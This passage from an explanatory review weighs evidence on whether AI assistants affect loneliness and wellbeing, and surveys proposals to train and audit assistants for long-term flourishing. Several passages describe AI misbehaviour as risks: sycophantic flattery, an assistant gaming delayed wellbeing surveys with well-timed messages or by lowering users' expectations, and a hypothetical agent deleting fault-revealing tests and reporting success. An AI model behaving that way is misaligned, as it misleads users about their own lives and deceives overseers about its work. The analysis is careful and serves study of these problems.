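That is a very small difference, and the study is correlational. The researchers measured chatbot use, time with people and final wellbeing in the same follow-up survey, so spending less time with people could have led to more chatbot use, for example after a friend moved to another city. Nearly two-thirds of the original sample did not answer the second survey. Chatbot use at the start had no significant direct association with wellbeing a year later, which is a reason to doubt any large effect in either direction.

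However, Denton and colleagues cite research by Julian De Freitas and others which found that AI companions reduce loneliness, and other studies in which talking to a chatbot eased negative feelings. Both these findings and the surveys could be right if a companion comforts someone on a bad evening but takes up evenings she would otherwise spend with friends. A companion might still help someone who has no friends. The 2025 survey offers little support for this, because using chatbots for companionship was associated with lower wellbeing to about the same degree whether people had many close contacts or few. But a survey taken at one time can't show how those people would have felt without the chatbot.

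### Two weeks without an assistant

The best evidence on ordinary assistants comes from an experiment in which people stopped using them, as in earlier studies of Facebook. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 American ChatGPT users between May and July 2026. All of them used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to stop for fourteen days and 319 to stop for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services and checked whether participants had sent ChatGPT messages from any device.

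Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4 per cent of participants, and only 3.2 per cent of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection, so most participants were not looking for company. The table shows how the fourteen-day group differed from the one-day group, after allowing for their starting points.

| Outcome | Difference, in standard deviations | Statistically significant? |
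|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | Narrowly not |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | No |
| Loneliness two weeks after the experiment | −0.16 | Yes |
| Emotional state two weeks after | +0.08 | No |
| Wider psychological wellbeing two weeks after | +0.07 | No |

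Emotional state and wider wellbeing did not change significantly during the fourteen days either. Of the three main outcomes, then, only loneliness improved.

Zhao and colleagues planned a study large enough to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, three times the effect they found. Repeated surveys made their estimate more precise than that plan implies, but the result is still consistent with a true reduction in loneliness of between about 0.01 and 0.19 standard deviations. Studies of this size also tend to exaggerate small effects. If the true reduction were 0.05, only estimates of about 0.09 or more would be statistically significant, so any significant result would overstate the reduction.

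Dropout is another concern, because about 86 per cent of the fourteen-day group completed the experiment's final survey, compared with 74 per cent of the one-day group. The extra people who stayed make up about 14 per cent of those who finished in the fourteen-day group. To produce the whole difference in loneliness, they would need to have improved by roughly 0.7 standard deviations more than everybody else. That seems unlikely, but a smaller difference could account for part of the result. The researchers obtained similar estimates when they adjusted for dropout and when they used the simpler analysis they had preregistered.

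As in the Facebook experiments, people's expectations may have influenced their answers, and having the control group stop for a day reduces this problem only slightly. Those in the fourteen-day group could also earn $80 for complying, compared with $5.71 for the others. Their self-reports should be treated with some caution, because two weeks later they said they were using AI much less than the others, but the difference was small and not statistically significant among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records.

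The experiment therefore provides fair evidence that regular use of an assistant can make people slightly lonelier. It does not show that assistants are causing an epidemic of loneliness or that people would be happier without them. It also excluded anyone who would not stop using an assistant for $40 a week, presumably including some of the people who benefit most.

### Efficiency and the people one stops asking

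The most interesting finding concerns how practical tasks affect contact with people. Suppose a man needs to know how to word a difficult email. ChatGPT takes a minute. Asking a colleague would take ten minutes of his time and ten of hers, so a metric that counts working time shows a saving of 19 minutes. In those ten minutes they might also have talked about her new baby, which the metric leaves out. (The figures are invented.)

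Some participants described this kind of substitution, such as asking relatives for recipes or discussing ideas with colleagues when they would normally have used AI. But only 7.7 per cent of the fourteen-day group's written answers explicitly mentioned turning to people in place of an assistant. Another 9.2 per cent mentioned more free time or fewer distractions from spending less time on their devices, and a break from any absorbing website might have the same effect. Overall, 41.5 per cent said their social interactions had improved, 42.3 per cent noticed little or no change and 8.8 per cent reported worse or mixed results.

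Working time hardly changed when participants went without assistants, though people might be expected to work longer without them if assistants save time. Assistants may still save time, because participants may have worked the same hours and finished less. The study did not measure what they produced. Zhao and colleagues cite experimental evidence that AI assistance raises productivity, and they consider giving it up altogether neither practical nor desirable. The time saved is valuable if, for example, it lets a nurse finish her notes in time to see her children.

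The effect on the colleague is missing too. She might enjoy the question, or she may already have been interrupted several times that morning. Asking an assistant instead spares her the interruption and spares the man the embarrassment of asking. It also helps people who have no colleague to ask, or who have a question, such as one about a rash, that they would not raise with anyone they know. A full account would weigh these benefits against the loss of company, but no study described here measures them all.

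Whether the loss appears depends on the measure. An analyst who used only life satisfaction might record no harm, since wider wellbeing did not change significantly. The United Nations dashboard could show the loss because it lists loneliness separately. Loneliness matters on all four accounts of wellbeing, so it should not be ignored just because a broad index showed no significant change over two weeks, though that result is a good reason to think the effect is modest.

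Zhao and colleagues also found a larger reduction in loneliness among people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, but no relationship between the reduction and daily minutes of use. They suggest that assistants gradually become part of people's routines. If so, short trials would understate the long-term effect, but people who adopted ChatGPT early may differ from later users in other ways.

### The argument about short-sighted training

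Denton and her colleagues, who work at Google, use the term *alignment myopia* for training AI on immediate preferences without enough attention to later consequences. They start from the premise that approval captures immediate benefits well. They then review research suggesting that repeated use can cause harms that appear only after months, or only when many people behave the same way. If both claims are right, a system trained on approval will tend to favour the benefits and neglect the harms. The paper contains no new data, and the research it reviews varies considerably in strength across the four facets of wellbeing it covers.

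The cognitive facet covers learning, creativity and critical thinking. Assistants reduce mental effort and help people do things they could not do before, but unused skills fade. The paper has some direct evidence of this from a year-long study of cancer specialists, in which early productivity gains came with a gradual erosion of expertise. This is more serious than losing a skill one no longer needs, because specialists need their own judgment to notice when the AI is wrong. The effects on learning also depend on design. Older tutoring programs improved learning, and some studies of carefully designed AI tools are encouraging. The paper also suggests that people who learn less will add less to society's shared knowledge, but acknowledges that this is speculation.

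In the social facet, people can use an assistant to practise a hard conversation or to relieve isolation. The evidence of harm includes the research on flattery and quarrels and, now, a small effect of practical use found in the deactivation experiment. The paper also raises the concern that people who grow used to one-sided relationships will weaken society's norm of give and take, though nobody has yet shown that this is happening.

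The affective facet concerns emotions. A chatbot can calm an anxious person immediately, and the paper reports lasting benefits for some people who already have moderate social networks. It also cites research on emotional dependence; OpenAI's figure of 0.15 per cent is a rough indication of this. The paper's prediction of a more polarised and volatile public mood is mostly conjecture, and one of the main references for it is a 2015 book, which predates these assistants.

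Identity and agency, the last facet, covers self-worth, control over one's life and a sense of purpose. Some research finds that AI makes workers feel more competent and autonomous. Zhao's participants, by contrast, felt more competent and autonomous than the control group two weeks after their break, though not when it ended. Both findings could be true if AI makes people feel capable at a task while it is available but leaves them doubting themselves when it isn't. The paper also describes rare, documented cases in which chatbots harmed people by reinforcing their delusions. It warns that whole professions may lose their sense of worth as AI takes over their skills, but this is a forecast.

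Even where the harm is real, training on approval may not be its cause, and Denton and colleagues accept that other things contribute. Approval ratings plausibly encourage flattery, and changing the reward could reduce it, but that may not stop assistants from displacing contact with other people. If a woman used to ring her mother for recipes, a blunt assistant that gives accurate recipes will replace the call just as well as a flattering one. The deactivation experiment removed assistants altogether, so it cannot show whether a different training objective would have left people less lonely. Testing that would require giving similar people assistants with different objectives and following them for months.

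Denton and colleagues recognise the danger of paternalism and do not want to replace people's immediate preferences with a single fixed idea of their long-term good. The woman who wants a recipe at six o'clock has hungry children and may have spoken to her mother that morning. If an assistant answered by suggesting that she call her mother, she would be irritated and have good reason to press thumbs-down.

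## Proposals to make wellbeing the stated objective of AI systems

Since 2020, engineers, psychologists and AI researchers have proposed making people's wellbeing an explicit aim of AI systems. The mildest proposals leave the objective unchanged and measure the system's effects on people. Others would change the targets of the staff who build the system, how developers train it, or the criteria companies use to decide whether to invest in it. There is some evidence that current objectives do harm, but almost none yet that these replacements would do better.

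### Assessing the effects on people

In May 2020 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published IEEE 7010, a technical standard on AI and human wellbeing. The standard is still active, according to IEEE (2020). Musikanski (2020), who chaired the standard's working group, traces it partly to an event about judging AI by its effects on people and the planet as well as on profit.

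In *IEEE 7010*, Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020) explain the procedure, which they helped to write. The company that makes the route planner in the first example would start by asking what the system is, what need it meets, who uses it, who else it might affect, and what good or harm is likely. It would then interview drivers and residents. Next it would choose indicators from twelve domains, including health, work, community and the environment, and record the source of each indicator and the reason for choosing it. One indicator could be how many hours residents of the affected streets sleep, which the company would measure before and after changing the routes. It would repeat the process as it learned more.

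IEEE 7010 is a "recommended practice", so it makes recommendations rather than setting the mandatory requirements of a full standard. It produces a dashboard of separate indicators, so somebody still has to decide how many minutes of driving are worth an hour of sleep. But the discussion would at least include the residents, whom the planner's objective left out.

Stray (2020), in *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being*, notes that the standard in effect compares users with non-users before and after a change, much as the Seattle study compared workers inside and outside the city. He found no published example. The method is also less accurate when a system affects non-users. In an invented example, an assistant lowers its users' life satisfaction by 0.10 points because they see less of their friends, and lowers that of the friends, who don't use it, by 0.06. The comparison would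 show a loss of only 0.04 points. Comparing whole towns or universities would avoid most of this error.

### Involving people in the choice of metric

Stray wants wellbeing metrics to influence decisions directly. In his procedure, a company identifies the affected community and chooses a metric with its members. The company makes that metric a target for managers, part of the algorithm's objective, or both, then checks the results and revises the metric. Giving managers the target allows more remedies, because a ranking program can only reorder posts, while a manager can replace the ranking with a list in date order.

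One of Stray's examples is a charity that matches donated food with volunteer drivers and local organisations. Each group helped researchers build a numerical model of the trade-offs it preferred, such as how to weigh a driver's travel time against a neighbourhood's poverty. The software ranks the possible matches according to each model, and a voting rule combines the rankings. The people affected therefore set the weights themselves, which would be much harder on a large platform. In a post on the Partnership on AI blog, Stray concedes that there is no obvious way to ask a billion users what to optimise for.

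Stray argues that most people would leave extra settings alone, though offering them would be simpler. Even if people did change them, a driver's settings do nothing for the people asleep on the street. His main cases, Facebook and YouTube, show that companies can build survey answers into an algorithm's objective. Neither company reported consulting users about which metric to use or published the effect on users' wellbeing.

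### Training assistants for later outcomes

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, want every provider of chat assistants to offer at least one mode trained and tested for long-term wellbeing. Users would choose whether to switch it on and whether the assistant acts as a concierge that carries out tasks, a collaborator that helps think problems through, or a coach that challenges them. Immediate approval would remain the objective for jobs such as coding and summarising.

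Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps asking an assistant what a romantic interest's ambiguous messages mean. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once. If the assistant repeats it for weeks, the user may put off an honest look at the relationship, yet rating each answer separately would not penalise this. Anderson and colleagues propose asking users days or weeks later about matters such as regret and progress towards their goals. Developers would first use the responses to evaluate assistants, and would train assistants on them only after checking that they were valid measures.

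Anderson and colleagues cite evidence of faults in existing assistants. In research by Lennart Luettgau and others, people readily followed personal advice from AI, but their wellbeing did not improve. This is a reason to look for another objective, though Anderson and colleagues have not tested the mode they propose. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) describes a more direct experiment by Ibrahim and others, who assigned people to more or less sycophantic chatbots for three weeks. People with the more sycophantic chatbots ended up less satisfied with in-person contact but were more likely to return to the chatbot. This suggests that changing how an assistant behaves can affect its users' social lives, which experiments that removed assistants altogether could not show.

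*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) proposes changes at every stage of AI development. The group, which includes employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, uses "positive alignment" to mean AI that stays safe and also actively supports *flourishing*, a broad term for wellbeing that usually includes meaning, character and relationships. Developers would add more examples of considerate behaviour and of ethical reasoning from different cultures to the training data. They would also reward qualities such as honesty and helpfulness separately, and design an assistant's memory to put a user's lasting projects ahead of passing impulses.

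Laukkonen and colleagues propose measuring both the model's moral reasoning and changes in the people who use it, ideally over long periods. To get earlier signs, they suggest checking whether users feel more autonomous, competent and connected, and whether someone the assistant has helped can later do the task alone. The last test would distinguish the student who has mastered a topic from the one who can no longer start an essay unaided, which counting return visits cannot do.

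Their proposal is a research programme, and most of it is untested. In the closest thing to a trial, 1,000 people, chosen to represent the population, drafted principles that Anthropic used to train a model. The model showed less social bias and did equally well on standard benchmarks. So the public can help to set a model's principles without an obvious loss of performance, but neither result concerns users' wellbeing.

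### A return on flourishing

Ruan and colleagues address companies and governments that are deciding whether to adopt AI. They define

Return on Flourishing = Δ*F* ÷ *C*,

where Δ*F* is the change in flourishing and *C* is the resources invested. *F* is a weighted sum of physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing, which they would estimate from surveys and from records such as sick leave.

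Ruan and colleagues imagine an organisation that introduces AI into 2,000 office jobs over twelve months, starting in some units and using the rest for comparison. Output rises by 15 per cent and errors fall by 12 per cent, but staff lose autonomy, financial security and meaning in their work. An ordinary business case would justify the change. Ruan and colleagues would send it back for redesign, perhaps with guaranteed jobs or a share of the gains for staff, because they add conditions that a high total cannot override. No dimension may fall below an agreed level, and no affected group may suffer an unacceptable loss. The return must also be positive compared with what would have happened anyway, be robust to other reasonable weights, and match or exceed that of the feasible alternatives.

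The conditions are more convincing than the ratio. Suppose one design costs £1 million and adds 10 units of flourishing, while another costs £10 million and adds 50. The first adds twice as much flourishing per pound, but the second adds five times as much in total. A ratio is more useful for spreading a fixed budget over many small projects than for choosing a single design for an office.

Some of the indicators are also doubtful. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that more sick leave can mean worse health or better access to care. They also list divorce rates as a measure of relationships, although a woman who divorces a violent husband is better off. They have run no field trial or randomised test, have not calibrated the weights, and say the measure is not ready to serve as an AI system's reward.

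### What laboratories promise and what benchmarks test

AI companies also publish principles for their models. In one training method, the model criticises and rewrites its own answers to fit a written list of principles, so the wording can affect what it learns. Laukkonen and colleagues describe two sets of principles. OpenAI's Model Spec, first released in May 2024, sets out whose instructions take priority, and an update in December 2025 added directions to love humanity and be curious and warm. Anthropic's constitution for its assistant Claude, issued in January 2026, is about eighty pages long. It relies more on ethical reasoning than on prohibitions, and prioritises helpfulness and ethics alongside safety.

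On this account, the documents mainly describe a character. Warmth is good in an adviser, but a flattering assistant can seem warm too. Laukkonen and colleagues think companies still need to specify which aspects of wellbeing a model should support and how to balance conflicting ideas of a good life. OpenAI's earlier statement that people should leave having done what they came for is closer to a measurable goal.

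Benchmarks test whether models behave well towards users. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) combines 809 metrics from 26 existing benchmarks. Its developers ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten leading models, six for each metric and model, in matched scenarios for teenagers and adults. Another model graded the conversations, and human experts reviewed its grading. The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7 per cent of evaluations but avoided the specified harms in only 53.1 per cent. The harm-avoidance rate depends on which scenarios the designers chose, so it does not measure how often assistants harm people in ordinary conversations. Because the users were simulated, the study could not measure effects on people's lives.

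The Flourishing AI Benchmark grades answers on seven dimensions, such as relationships, health, finances and faith. The scoring questions in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) favour answers that endorse the benchmark's principles. An answer gets 3 points for mentioning a dimension's principles, a further 4 for agreeing with at least half of them, and a further 5 for agreeing with at least three-quarters, for a total of 12. Being concise earns only 0.25, so a long answer that endorses the principles could easily outscore a short, practical one. According to Ruan and colleagues, the first 28 models tested did worst on faith and spirituality, character and virtue, and meaning and purpose. A low score on faith may mean that a model supports religious users poorly, or only that it avoids the subject.

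### A reward that arrives six weeks late

Benchmarks grade what an assistant writes. To reward it for what happens afterwards, a company could ask users the life-satisfaction question six weeks after they seek advice, and train the assistant to raise the answers. The woman who wants to leave her job and sell candles would by then have some idea whether anyone buys them. (The figures in this example are invented.)

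The delay is a problem because ten rounds of feedback and training would take over a year, and the company might replace the underlying model in that time. Six weeks may also be too short to show whether she can make a living.

Users' answers are noisy too. If they have a standard deviation of 2 points, and better advice adds 0.02 points on average, the company needs about 157,000 replies for each of two versions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Adjusting for users' answers before the conversation might reduce that to 100,000. A company with hundreds of millions of users could collect that many and learn which version was better overall. It would learn much less about which advice had helped, because each person's score reflects everything she discussed with the assistant in those six weeks.

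Missing survey replies can reverse the result. Suppose a candid version leaves 90 per cent of users at 7 and 10 per cent at 4, an average of 6.7. A flattering version encourages more bad decisions and leaves 80 per cent at 7 and 20 per cent at 4, an average of 6.4. Normally 30 per cent of users reply, but only 5 per cent of the flattering version's unhappy users do, because most have cancelled their subscriptions. The flattering version then averages about 6.9 among those who reply, so it appears to be the better one. The company could guard against this by contacting a random sample of those who did not reply.

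Most changes in a person's satisfaction come from events unrelated to an AI assistant, such as a pay rise or a breakup, which matter far more than one conversation. If a company randomly assigns users to two versions of the assistant, these events affect both groups about equally, so the comparison remains fair. But training requires rewards for particular answers, and comparing whole versions doesn't show which answers to reward.

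Anderson and colleagues suggest using a second model to predict the eventual outcome from the conversation so far. The assistant's reward at each step can then be the change in that prediction. Suppose the prediction for the candle seller starts at 6.5, rises to 6.6 when the assistant asks about her savings, and reaches 6.7 when it suggests trying a weekend stall first. Six weeks later she answers 7. The rewards are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which total 0.5, the gap between her answer and the first prediction.

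The prediction model may overrate the effect of flattery. For example, its predicted score might rise from 6.5 to 6.9 when the assistant calls her plan brave, but she later answers 6. The rewards would be 0.4 and −0.9, a total of −0.5, so her answer would correct the mistake. If she never replies, or the company trains on predictions alone to avoid the wait, the assistant still gets the 0.4 reward. The prediction model then becomes another reward model that an assistant can over-optimise. Anderson and colleagues also point out that this method helps to assign credit but does not determine what to reward.

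For now, the delayed survey is much more promising for comparing versions than for rewarding individual answers, which supports their plan to use it for evaluation first.

### Raising the score without improving the life

An assistant that learns from survey answers could learn to influence them. It might send a cheerful message on the morning of the survey, or remind the user of everything that went well that month. If good advice raises the survey score by 0.02 points and the message raises it by 0.1, training will favour the message. Stray warns in a post on the Partnership on AI blog that optimising only for survey responses is likely to fail in predictable ways. Anderson and colleagues say that existing research programmes do not train assistants for long-term wellbeing, so this failure is still a prediction.

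An independent organisation could run the survey, with dates and wording that the assistant's developers do not know in advance. That would prevent a well-timed message from skewing the results. But if the assistant had spent six weeks persuading a tenant on the noisy street that nobody in a city sleeps before midnight, she might still sincerely report higher satisfaction because she expects less.

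Lowering expectations can be legitimate, as when a counsellor helps a man accept an injury that no treatment can cure, and he may be grateful. The tenant's case differs because she could have campaigned for quiet or moved somewhere quieter. It would therefore help to check facts that persuasion cannot change, such as hours slept, and to ask people whether they approve of the advice once they know the alternatives.

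### Who decides what is good for the user?

Critics of these proposals object that an assistant trained to improve people's lives will start to run them. Anderson and colleagues reply that users would choose the mode, see a brief reason whenever the assistant disagreed, and could overrule it. Laukkonen and colleagues similarly distinguish guidance that a person has authorised from goals that someone else sets for them. These answers work well for a man who asks a coach to hold him to his plan to stop drinking.

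They also limit what the mode can achieve. If Stray is right that most people keep the default settings, most will keep an assistant trained on approval, and those who most enjoy flattery may be the least likely to switch. Making the wellbeing mode the default would reach these users but weaken the claim that they chose it. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that defaults and labels can steer people even when a mode is optional, and want auditors to examine both.

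People also disagree about what a good life is. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (2026) judges AI by the standards of one religion, while Chinese law requires generative AI systems to follow the Communist Party's core socialist values. Laukkonen and colleagues accept that no neutral standpoint exists. They would let communities adapt a common base model to their own values, with many institutions overseeing the results. This avoids imposing one company's ideals on everybody, but a teenager may not share the values of the community that adapts her assistant. The researchers ask whether individuals, communities, companies or governments should define flourishing, and do not claim to have a technical answer.

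A narrower objective, such as preventing specific harms, would avoid some of the dispute about wellbeing. People of different religions, politics and ages can agree that an assistant should not encourage a delusion or keep a distressed person talking late into the night.

### Non-users and revenue

Even a perfect survey of users would miss other people affected by an AI system, such as the sister in the family quarrel. Anderson and colleagues would add limits on harm to other people, and Ruan and colleagues would count every substantially affected group. Both proposals require someone to identify those people, which is feasible for the staff of an office or the residents of a street. But an assistant's maker cannot interview everyone its users talk about, so research on particular kinds of harm will have to supply some of the missing information.

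Companies may also lose money. Anderson and colleagues point out that usage-based prices and targets for keeping customers reward continued conversation, even when a user would be better off with less. Ruan and colleagues would have a system maximise

α*Π* + β*F*,

where *Π* is profit, output or another conventional goal, *F* is flourishing, and α and β are weights. A company could adopt this formula and set β close to zero.

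The conflict between profit and wellbeing can be smaller than it appears. One YouTube executive recalled that when the company stopped recommending tabloid-style videos, viewing time had fallen by half a per cent after three weeks. Within three months it had risen above its old level as people found videos they liked better. Stray concludes that past data can overstate the loss from a change, because customers and suppliers have not yet adapted to it. However, he does not expect profit and wellbeing to align as a rule. The YouTube example is also a favourable one, since it comes from a company's account of its own good decisions.

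### Maximising, floors, audits and choice

How a company uses a wellbeing measure can matter as much as which measure it uses. Suppose an employer of 2,000 people can introduce AI in several ways. (The figures are invented.)

| Design | Saving a year | Average change in life satisfaction | Change for the worst-affected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automate as much as possible | £10 million | −0.10 | −0.60 |
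| Automate and raise pay | £6 million | +0.10 | −0.50 |
| Automate less and retrain staff | £5 million | +0.06 | −0.10 |
| Change nothing | £0 | 0 | 0 |

An employer that maximises savings will choose the first design, and one that maximises average satisfaction will choose the second. Valuing satisfaction at £13,000 a WELLBY and adding it to the savings also favours the second, with a total of £8.6 million. An employer that maximises savings but lets no group lose more than 0.2 points will choose the third. If it let no group lose anything, it would change nothing and give up both the saving and the gain in average satisfaction.

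Wellbeing floors protect people whose losses an average would hide, but a strict floor can block changes that help almost everyone. Floors are also hard to enforce with noisy data. Checking six dimensions of flourishing for ten groups of staff takes 60 comparisons, and if each has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, about three will seem to breach the floor in a typical year even if nothing has got worse. Floors work better for severe, easily recognised harms than for small changes in a survey score.

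Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, proposes a related safeguard. Before a system acts, a separate layer would have to record how far ahead it had considered the consequences, whose interests it had included, and which losses would be irreversible. It would refer hard cases to people. Without this check, an agent told to clean up a software project might delete the tests that reveal faults and report success. Chang leaves testing the design to later work.

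An audit measures wellbeing without making it part of the system's objective, so the system has no training incentive to distort the answers. But an audit needs someone with the power to act on it, because the employer could still choose the first design, learn a year later that one group was miserable, and do nothing. The audit score can also gradually become a target. If a company builds twenty versions of an assistant and always releases the one with the best score, it is optimising for that score, although less intensively than if it trained the assistant on it. A quantilizer would also limit how strongly a system optimises for a measure.

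Leaving the choice to users suits decisions that mainly affect the person choosing, such as which coach to have, but the employer's 2,000 staff have to share one design. Choice is also difficult when someone's wishes change during a conversation. Chang uses the story of Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast because he knew the Sirens' song would change his mind. Anderson and colleagues would let a user overrule the coach at any moment, so the man who is trying to stop drinking could switch it off at midnight. As a compromise, he could decide in advance, while sober, that switching it off takes effect the next morning.
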